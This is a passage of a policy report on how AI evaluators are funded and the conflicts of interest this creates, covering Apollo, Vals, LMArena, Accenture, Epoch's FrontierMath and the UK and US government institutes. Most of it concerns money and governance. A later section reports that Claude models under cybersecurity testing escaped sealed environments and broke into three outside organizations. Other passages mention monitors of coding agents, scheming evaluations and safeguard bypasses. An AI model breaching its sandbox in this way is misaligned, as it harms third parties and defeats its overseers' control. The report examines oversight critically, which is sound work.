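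Apollo has also published four rules from its internal policy on conflicts of interest:

- It doesn't accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organization off the evaluation of that organization.
- It doesn't accept work that would misrepresent its research or its results.

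Fair market value is hard to establish for AI evaluations because METR works for free and there are few sellers to compare. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, noted that few outside organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Still, the cheap, skimped pollution audits in Gujarat support the aim of charging full price. Charging too much would also be a problem, because the excess would work like a gift. Apollo's policy gives no prices, so outsiders can't check whether its fees are too low or too high.

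### From grants to fees

Apollo Research began in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established organization that receives donations and handles legal duties for a new group. Apollo said in its launch post that it would hire once it had closed its funding gap. That June, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $1,535,480, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. It followed this with $2,178,700 for general support.

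By its first anniversary, Apollo Research (2024) had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had hired it to build tests for deception. Apollo had grown from seven to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, but raising money had taken far more of its leaders' time than they expected. It had also lost candidates to industry because it couldn't match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough.

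When Apollo Research published its *18-month update* in December 2024, it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums year after year. It wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries". It also reported income from contracts with governments and leading AI companies, but gave no amounts.

At that point Apollo planned to leave its sponsor and operate as an independent American nonprofit. In January 2026, it announced that it was instead leaving to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo had told its funders since 2023 that it might do this.

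Apollo's decision to charge was separate from its decision to become a for-profit company. It had already been selling its services for more than a year and a half as a nonprofit. It converted because it wanted investors' money to build a product, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell.

### Investors, intellectual property and the board

Apollo raised that money in a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and Apollo named nine other investors, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to raise, but it did not say how much it raised or what share of the company they received.

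The new company also needed the nonprofit's intellectual property. Donors had paid for that work, so taking it for free would have used charitable gifts to benefit private shareholders. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the nonprofit that amount. This was a sensible precaution because Apollo's leaders had ties to both the buyer and the seller. The announcement did not include the price or the valuer's name. Apollo intended the nonprofit to spend its remaining money on its original mission, such as building up the field of evaluations, but had not settled the details.

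To protect its mission from commercial pressure, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". The directors who hold them must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticized OpenAI. He had been an official adviser to Apollo since 2024, so he knows the organization well and is not a complete outsider.

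The board had three seats at the time of the conversion, so Kokotajlo had one vote in three. If it grows to five, he will have one in five, and at six the two mission directors will have a third of the votes. Their mandate affects how they may vote, but the announcement doesn't give them a veto or explain who appoints or removes them. A director whom the investors can dismiss is less free to oppose them. Luthien, another AI safety company that became a PBC, has a charter that lets an outside body elect a similar director, though it has postponed filling the seat. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

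### Apollo's reasons for charging

Apollo's leaders argued that demand for their research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. Charging for each model suits this growth because income rises with the number of models tested, whereas a general grant stays the same size however many developers ask for help.

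Grants are also temporary. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on AI capability evaluations, it expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $5 million and to last from six months to two years. It set a higher bar for for-profit applicants, so Apollo's conversion to a for-profit may have made grants harder to get. Apollo still expects philanthropy to fund part of its governance work and some of its research.

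The argument from demand was strongest in 2024, when Apollo was losing candidates for lack of money. By late 2025, large grants were available for similar work. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research, made two months before Apollo announced its conversion, was almost ten times the size of Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo combined. Apollo might have raised a comparable sum as a nonprofit, but much of it would probably have come from Coefficient, which could have left Apollo as dependent on one donor as Epoch AI is.

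Apollo also argues that the field should model itself on "larger, well-established industries", in which assessors expect to be paid. Auditors do bill the companies they audit, but the law requires public companies to buy an audit. According to a 2026 article in Fortune, AI evaluation already has much of the expertise it needs, at Apollo among other places, but lacks "a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation". Apollo can charge a fee without such a requirement, but until governments create one, a developer that dislikes its evaluator can stop buying evaluations.

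Unlike Apollo, the AI auditing institute AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free model use from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested pooled industry funding to pay for audits on a larger scale. Apollo may have a similar mechanism in mind for later.

### Pressure from clients and investors

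The renewal problem described earlier applies to Apollo, but Apollo has still been willing to confront a client. In early December 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced Apollo's pilot there, Apollo's head of research publicly accused OpenAI of withholding promised access, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's research chief replied that Apollo's head of research had misrepresented the company's plans. An evaluator intent on pleasing its client would have kept the complaint private, though complaining about access is less risky than publishing a damning finding.

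A fee can also narrow the work, because both sides have to agree on what the developer is buying. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, argued that embedded auditing will fail if auditors are "hired to do a specific job" and don't get the access an employee has. But METR and Transluce accepted narrow scopes at OpenAI without payment, so fees can't be the main cause.

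Apollo's investors, unlike donors, will expect a financial return, which could come from dividends if Apollo grows or from a sale to another company. AI developers are among the likely buyers. According to a report relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. A developer that bought Apollo would own one of its evaluators, and Apollo's investors might have good financial reasons to accept an offer.

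The investors provided the seed money for Apollo's product, now called Watcher. It monitors coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. One part blocks an agent's undesirable actions as they happen or redirects the agent, and another lets a company review what its agents have done, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Apollo planned to offer the product first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. The leading developers fit that description, although the update doesn't name any customers.

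Apollo sells Watcher, a product that overlaps with its evaluations. Its current work at OpenAI includes assessing whether the company's safeguards would detect a model working against its developers. If Apollo finds the safeguards weak, it helps make the case for products like Watcher. If a developer already uses Watcher, Apollo would be criticizing its own product with the same finding. Selling Watcher could therefore bias a report in either direction, and readers would need to know whether the developer was a customer to guess which.

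Apollo partly separates its evaluation and monitoring businesses. Its scheming researchers, who study whether models covertly pursue their own goals, run the evaluations, and a different team works on monitoring. But the monitoring team does both research and product development, and both teams work under the same chief executive. Apollo also publishes its monitoring findings so that developers can improve their own systems, which limits how much it can gain by exaggerating those systems' weaknesses.

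### Which objections Apollo's rules answer

Apollo wrote its four rules before the conversion, and they deal with developers' money better than with the pressures of running a company.

| Objection | Apollo's safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A developer could pay more for a reassuring result | Ban on pay that depends on the outcome | The next contract may still depend on this result |
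| A developer could win goodwill with a gift or an investment | Ban on separate grants and investments | Sales of Watcher to the developer |
| Staff could profit from a developer's success | Recusal of staff with a financial interest | Staff who hope for a job there |
| A developer could pay for a misleading report | Ban on work that would misrepresent the research | Accurate answers to questions that are too narrow |
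| Investors could push Apollo to please large customers | None of the four rules, though the mission seats help | Mission directors are a minority |
| One client could supply most of Apollo's income | None | All of it |

Apollo loses the least from the ban on pay that depends on the outcome, because its largest clients may not want such deals anyway. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI also has a rule against tying assessors' pay to their results.

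The ban on grants and investments also stops a developer from giving Apollo general funding with no defined work attached, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from a reward. The published rule covers money from "organizations" that Apollo evaluates, but it's unclear whether that includes a grant from the OpenAI Foundation or a donation from an OpenAI employee, which METR would refuse. Apollo published only some details of its policy, so the full version may cover these cases.

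The recusal rule also has a gap now that Apollo is a company. Startups usually give their staff shares, and if Apollo does so, its evaluators will own part of a business whose value depends on contracts with the developers they evaluate. Recusal can't solve this, because nearly everyone would have to withdraw. Apollo could instead pay the staff who run evaluations only in salary, but that would make it harder to compete with developers' job offers.

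The ban on misrepresentation is the only rule about the content of the work. It gives Apollo a reason to refuse a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support, even if the client wants it. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. The rule doesn't stop a client from narrowing the questions Apollo investigates.

### How much of Apollo's income comes from one client

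None of these rules limits how much of its income Apollo can earn from a single developer, and that share largely determines how much harm losing the developer could do. Suppose an evaluator's income just covers its spending and it has enough savings to operate for R months without income. If it loses a client that supplied a share s of its income and cuts no costs, its savings will last R ÷ s months. In 2024 Apollo had enough savings for about nine months on average, so the table below uses R = 9. The client shares are invented.

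| Share of income from the lost client | How long the savings would last |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 years |
| 25% | 3 years |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 90% | 10 months |

An evaluator that gets 10% of its income from one client could publish a harsh report and take its time finding new work, but one that gets 90% would have to replace the client or start laying off staff within a year. Apollo may have more savings now that it has investors, but it raised their money to build its product.

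Apollo doesn't appear to disclose what share of its income comes from the companies it evaluates. Its two updates from 2024 described its finances in general terms. One gave the number of commercial contracts, and the other gave the number of months its savings would last. Its 2026 announcements about its conversion and new work give no income figures, and the posts listed on its blog from its launch to October 2026 include no financial accounts. The conversion has probably made Apollo's finances harder to follow, because American nonprofits have to make their tax returns public and private companies don't.

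Outsiders can see only which developers Apollo works with, and OpenAI is a frequent one. Apollo tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service and o1 model in 2024, studied ways to train OpenAI's models not to scheme in 2025, and assigned six people to the 2026 pilot. Apollo's website lists 36 staff, so the pilot occupies about a sixth of them for four months. The staffing figures give little idea of OpenAI's share of Apollo's income, because the price of the work isn't public and some of the other 30 people bring in no fees.

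Each year, Apollo could publish the percentage of its income that comes from its largest client and say whether any developer it evaluates buys Watcher. It wouldn't have to name the client, and the percentage wouldn't reveal the price of any contract if Apollo kept its total income private.

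## How do commercial and commissioned evaluators earn their money?

Apollo is funded by fees, a monitoring product and investors. Other companies combine the same sources, and some also publish rankings of the developers they sell to. Large consultancies have begun selling evaluation to developers that are already their business partners. Nonprofits also do paid work, and a payment to Epoch AI for a mathematics benchmark is among the most disputed in the field.

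### Start-ups with investors

Vals AI works with institutions in fields such as law, banking and medicine to define typical tasks, then scores how well models do them. It keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in the models' training data. In August 2026 its chief executive announced that investors had put in $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, and that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 (Krishnan, *Series A*, 2026). CNBC reported that the company grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year.

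Krishnan describes business buyers most clearly. Some companies with large AI deployments use Vals to choose a model and to compare their own products with the best ones available. Another product, Vals Smith, lets anyone build a coding test from a code repository on GitHub and includes some free credits. A company about to spend millions on a model wants to know which one works, so these customers give Vals a reason to be accurate. They resemble the investors who used to pay for bond ratings.

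It is harder to tell what developers contribute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals's results in their model cards. Krishnan lists AI labs first among those who need independent measurement, because they "lack a credible way to demonstrate continued model progress." He doesn't say whether any of the five pays Vals. A developer that does pay would have a client's leverage over a company that ranks its models, and readers of the rankings would have no way to know.

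Some of Vals's backers and partners have financial ties to the companies it ranks. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the August round, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Vals built one of its new benchmarks with CoreWeave, which rents computing power to developers, including OpenAI. These ties are less direct than a fee, but an investor usually has more say in a company than a donor has in a charity.

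LMArena, renamed Arena in 2026, runs a public leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site ranks the models using millions of these choices. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as a free academic project. It became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations that September. Businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks, can pay to have its visitors test their models. By December these sales were running at $30 million a year, and in January 2026 investors valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to TechCrunch's *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (2026).

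Irregular, an Israeli start-up once called Pattern Labs, has a narrower market. It tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they withstand them, mostly for the companies that build the models. It raised $80 million in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*. Irregular has no public league table in which a developer could buy a better place, but it is in much the same position as Apollo because its clients are the companies whose models it tests.

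Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, serves both developers and the businesses that use their models. According to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*, eleven recent system cards name the company as a security evaluator, and it planned to spend part of the $40m it raised on closer relationships with the leading developers. Goodfire, a similar company, is using its own commercial platform in its work at OpenAI, according to thezvi.

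| Company | Main buyers | What they buy | Does it earn money from developers it ranks or tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Businesses choosing or building AI products | Benchmark results and custom tests | Not disclosed |
| LMArena | Developers and other businesses | Tests by the site's visitors | Yes |
| Irregular | Mostly developers | Security tests | Yes, but it publishes no ranking |
| Gray Swan | Developers and businesses that use AI | Security tests and support | Probably |

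High valuations add to the pressure to sell. In January 2026 investors valued LMArena at about 57 times its yearly sales, which makes sense only if they expect sales to grow several times over. If they would accept a valuation of ten times sales (an invented figure), LMArena would need to sell $170 million of evaluations a year to justify the same price. The quickest way to do that may be to sell more to the largest developers, which also compete for the top of its leaderboard. On the same assumption, Vals would need $40 million a year, which it could more plausibly earn from banks and law firms.

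### The dispute over LMArena's leaderboard

Large developers had advantages on the leaderboard before LMArena sold anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) analyzed about two million of the site's contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that LMArena had let a few developers test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The large developers' models also appeared in more contests, which gave those companies more data on what voters ask for and like. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open models together received about 30%.

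Private testing can inflate a score even when all the versions are equally good, because a score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer that enters 27 identical versions and keeps the best result can expect a score about 20 points too high. The points work like chess ratings, so a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of contests instead of 50%. That edge is small, but the leading models are often only a few points apart. The excess shrinks as the released model collects new votes.

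A developer may also find a version that voters really prefer, perhaps because its answers are longer or friendlier. Collecting more votes will not remove that advantage, even if the model is no better at difficult work.

LMArena replied that the study contained factual errors. It had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as it liked. LMArena said a company that submitted fewer had no grounds to call this unfair. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public couldn't use. It accepted one of the study's suggestions and said it would change how it selects models for contests.

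This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of bias, because an offer open to everyone still favors companies that can afford to build 27 versions. The study also had weaknesses. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the same leaderboard. They also identified the makers of some unreleased models by prompting the models to name their developer, which can give wrong answers.

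Fees can't explain what Singh and colleagues found, because LMArena started selling evaluations months after their data ended. A more likely explanation is that a leaderboard needs the newest models to attract visitors, and only developers can provide them. METR also depends on developers for access, but LMArena now depends on them for income as well.

### Why Anthropic pays Accenture

Accenture entered AI evaluation by buying Faculty, a British AI company. It completed the purchase in March 2026, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer (Accenture, 2026). Six months later, Anthropic chose Faculty to lead its first embedded evaluation. Faculty's staff will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended.

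By then Anthropic and Accenture were already close partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps businesses adopt Anthropic's Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Warner therefore runs the business that evaluates Claude while serving as technology chief of a firm that earns money by helping clients use it.

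On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent." The signatories wrote that, at a minimum, evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the leading developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They also ruled out ownership or control by those developers, and any payment that depends on the findings. The letter had more than 200 signatures by October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

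The signatories did not object to evaluation fees themselves. Under their conditions, Anthropic could pay Faculty for its work, as developers pay Apollo, if Faculty's owner, Accenture, had no other large business with Anthropic. Accenture does not meet the letter's conditions because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. Apollo could also fail to meet them if a developer it evaluates became a big customer for its monitoring product.

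When an evaluator does other business with a developer, the developer can cancel more work after a harsh report. Accenture could absorb such a loss far better than a start-up. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even a contract worth $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of that. But Arthur Andersen was also large, and it was not careful with Enron. At Accenture, the people most exposed to this pressure are the staff of the joint business group and anyone whose bonus or promotion depends on its sales. Accenture could keep them away from the evaluation and publish how it does so, though Warner's two jobs would make the separation incomplete.

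Anthropic justified paying Accenture directly by citing the urgency of the work. In the long term, it wants pooled or government funding, which it had already proposed in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

Urgency is a good reason to pay an evaluator, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Accenture. Anthropic could have hired a specialist with which it had no joint business group, and it was already talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own funding. The better argument for Accenture is that it can hire and train people on a scale that none of the existing evaluators can match. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluators as a group were "not robust enough right now."

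Anthropic also expects Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI to help with the evaluation. This is plausible because many failures appear only when a model does real work inside a company. But Accenture gains that knowledge from its commercial AI work, including the work that creates the conflict of interest.

The $1 billion that each company plans to spend is less firm than some coverage suggested. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* described the companies as "committing" the money, while Anthropic wrote that they "expect to invest" it over five years. Accenture will need to earn back its share, presumably by selling evaluations. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

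More clients would make Accenture's evaluation business less dependent on Anthropic, but developers' worries about trade secrets could make those clients harder to win. The Indian Express reported that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied only to individuals, Accenture could send different teams to different developers. If it applied to whole firms, each firm could have only one embedded client at a time, and small firms would find it hardest to replace a client they lost.

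### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, many of them hard enough to take specialists hours or days. Epoch AI published it in November 2024 with the help of more than 60 mathematicians, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. The funding became widely known only in January 2025, when a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong drew attention to it and wrote that many of the mathematicians had not been told. TechCrunch covered the complaint in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

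In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch explained that OpenAI had also received access to the test. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch was still finalizing. OpenAI therefore had most of the questions and answers when it announced its score, and its competitors did not. It had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

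Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, replied on LessWrong, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't named the company.

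There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, because it learns what kinds of problems to prepare for and can check which version of its model handles them best. The 50 withheld problems would reveal only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on those 50 problems and about 3 on the other 250. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 points between the two scores, so a developer could gain several points from having seen the questions without anyone being able to prove it.

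Epoch still published a result that OpenAI, its client, might not have liked. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. This lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's December figure was false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power.

After the complaints, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. On its *Funders* page, Epoch now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. To keep that promise, it will have to turn down contracts like the one OpenAI gave it in 2024, which prevented disclosure when readers most needed it. Before accepting work, Epoch also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, though this is one of several questions it weighs and not quite a fixed condition.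 Like Apollo, it tries not to undercharge, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants.

Epoch's page lists two further FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. It also lists a 2026 evaluation of a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath, so Epoch tested one client's product on a benchmark that a competing client had commissioned. The disclosures at least let Google's customers see this. Those customers would also need to know which problems OpenAI had seen, since a comparison of Google's system with OpenAI's models is fair only on problems that neither company had seen.

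### When a paid test harms outsiders

Paid tests can also affect people who have no part in the contract. In 2026, during cybersecurity tests run by Irregular, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed off and got into the real systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30, though the misconfigured tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

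Anthropic said that the behavior was unlikely to appear in ordinary use of Claude, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Seven weeks after the disclosure, when Anthropic announced Accenture's role, it wrote that independent embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility." That statement was about embedded evaluation in general, so it doesn't settle how Anthropic and Irregular should share the blame for these tests. Still, it would be odd for a developer to accept responsibility for its model when the evaluator is embedded but deny it when the evaluator is an outside contractor.

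A contractor in Irregular's position can't easily argue about blame in public. Correctly blaming the developer's instructions would embarrass a client, while admitting a fault in its own setup could scare off other clients and invite claims from the organizations whose systems the models entered. The developer also has reasons to be discreet, because it chose the contractor and the model was its own. Both companies may therefore prefer a short account that calls the problem a configuration error and leaves out who made it.

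An investigator with no stake in the contract is more likely to establish who made the error. Tom's Guide reported that METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents by October. METR had no fee from Anthropic to lose and had not designed the tests, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to see the records.

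## What do governments pay for, and what limits their evaluators?

Governments run their own AI evaluators, the best known being the UK AI Security Institute and its smaller American counterpart, and pay private evaluators such as METR and Apollo for research, tests and advice. Because the developer isn't paying in either case, it can't cancel a contract when it dislikes a finding. But the developer still controls access to its unreleased models, and government-run evaluators also answer to politicians.

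### Budgets and staff

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments on the risks, and funds research into ways to reduce them. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. METR, by comparison, has $71 million in commitments that may have to last several years.

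In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, nearly twice its current annual budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

An evaluator's budget can affect what it finds. The institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An attacker may let a model keep trying for much longer than a poorly funded evaluator can afford. Such an evaluator will therefore tend to understate the danger even if nobody pressures it.

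The American center is far more exposed to this problem. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. That is less than METR received in contributions in 2024, and would pay about 20 people at the highest salary METR has advertised, with nothing left for computing.

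In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have given the center $100 million a year, more than the British institute's £66 million. It would also have had the center license private auditors for the leading developers to hire. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the draft but doubted that it would pass. In November the center's allocation was still $10 million.

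| | UK AI Security Institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, with a further £120 million promised | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny," according to the Associated Press |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also runs NIST |
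| Legal power to demand an unreleased model | None | None |
| Legal power to stop a release | None | None |

### Consent to test and to publish

Neither body needs permission to test a model that is already public. The AI Security Institute has compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models that anyone can download, with that of leading closed models. Both bodies need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

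In July 2025 a British member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and did not promise any new powers.

The question came up again in the House of Lords in June 2026, according to the Hansard record *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. He wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such a launch, but the minister again offered no such power. She later said the institute focused on its "great relationships with frontier developers," which let it test their models and give them feedback. If the institute's access depends on good relationships, it has the same reason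 to stay cordial that METR has disclosed, even though taxpayers pay its staff.

An evaluator can lack information even when the developer cooperates. In April 2026 the institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

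It is less clear whether the institute needs a developer's consent to publish. The minister told the Lords that it publishes its findings, and it does publish many of them. But the institute doesn't say in its public description of its work whether a developer can delay, edit or block a report on an unreleased model.

The US rules are even harder to find out. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models. Transformer quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball complaining that the administration was classifying the details of how the system would work. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for information about the testing. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release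 Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether developers have a veto over publication.

A developer might also find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" test. That same June, according to a peer in the House of Lords, the American government gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to foreigners. The models soon became unavailable everywhere. Another peer understood that the government had acted because of a security flaw and relied on existing law. A government can therefore act on a finding even if its evaluator has no powers of its own. In Gujarat, honest audits led to cleaner factories mainly where the owners feared the regulator, and American developers now have some reason to be similarly afraid. But the threat is blunt, and the officials who can carry it out also control the evaluator.

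### Political control of the US center

The center had trouble keeping a leader in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, then reversed its decision during his onboarding. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

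In June the administration also reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August, members of Congress were asking about the missing reports. For readers, the halt has the same effect as a developer's veto, but it covers every developer at once.

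In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials from the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

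Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Defenders of the change think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since a center with $100 million and no freedom to publish might be very useful to the president, but the public would learn little from it.

Some of the secrecy may be for security, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers. But an evaluator can withhold the dangerous details and still publish its conclusions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows AI's risks to privacy, civil rights and consumers. A government's priorities can therefore narrow its evaluator's scope, much as a developer's priorities can narrow a private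 evaluator's.

### Political control of the British institute

Britain's institute has had an easier time. It has survived a change of governing party since its founding in 2023, and its budget is growing. Politicians have still shaped it. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote in a letter that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The research doesn't seem to have narrowed much, since the institute still lists work on whether AI could manipulate people or escape human control.

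The institute is also close to the prime minister's office. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two roles help findings reach decision-makers, but they also make it harder for the institute to contradict the government she helps to advise.

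Parliament has had less success getting the institute's attention. The Business and Trade Committee, which was studying AI and jobs, complained that it had been waiting almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting.

The best evidence of the institute's candor is a letter it sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have "significant limitations," according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also said there was no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

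Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But he agreed with the warning and wanted it to support his plan for an international agreement on AI. A harder test of the institute's independence would be publishing a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious flaw in a model that British public services already use.

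### When the government wants the industry to succeed

Governments that test AI companies also want those companies to invest, hire and pay taxes. In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the British minister Narayan wrote that the institute works with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth." A private evaluator with the same official aim would have to disclose it as a possible conflict of interest.

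The October package that gave the institute £120 million also put £60 million into a fund that invests in British AI companies. The fund has already backed Ineffable Intelligence, which builds models. If a company backed by the fund produced a model powerful enough to need testing, the institute would be judging a business its own government had invested in.

OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed to that package, offering up to £200 million in model credits, about three times the institute's yearly budget, to a new government laboratory for biological threats. The credits don't go to the institute, which limits the conflict of interest. But the government had not disclosed the terms when TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reported on the plan, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies were free to withdraw the credits.

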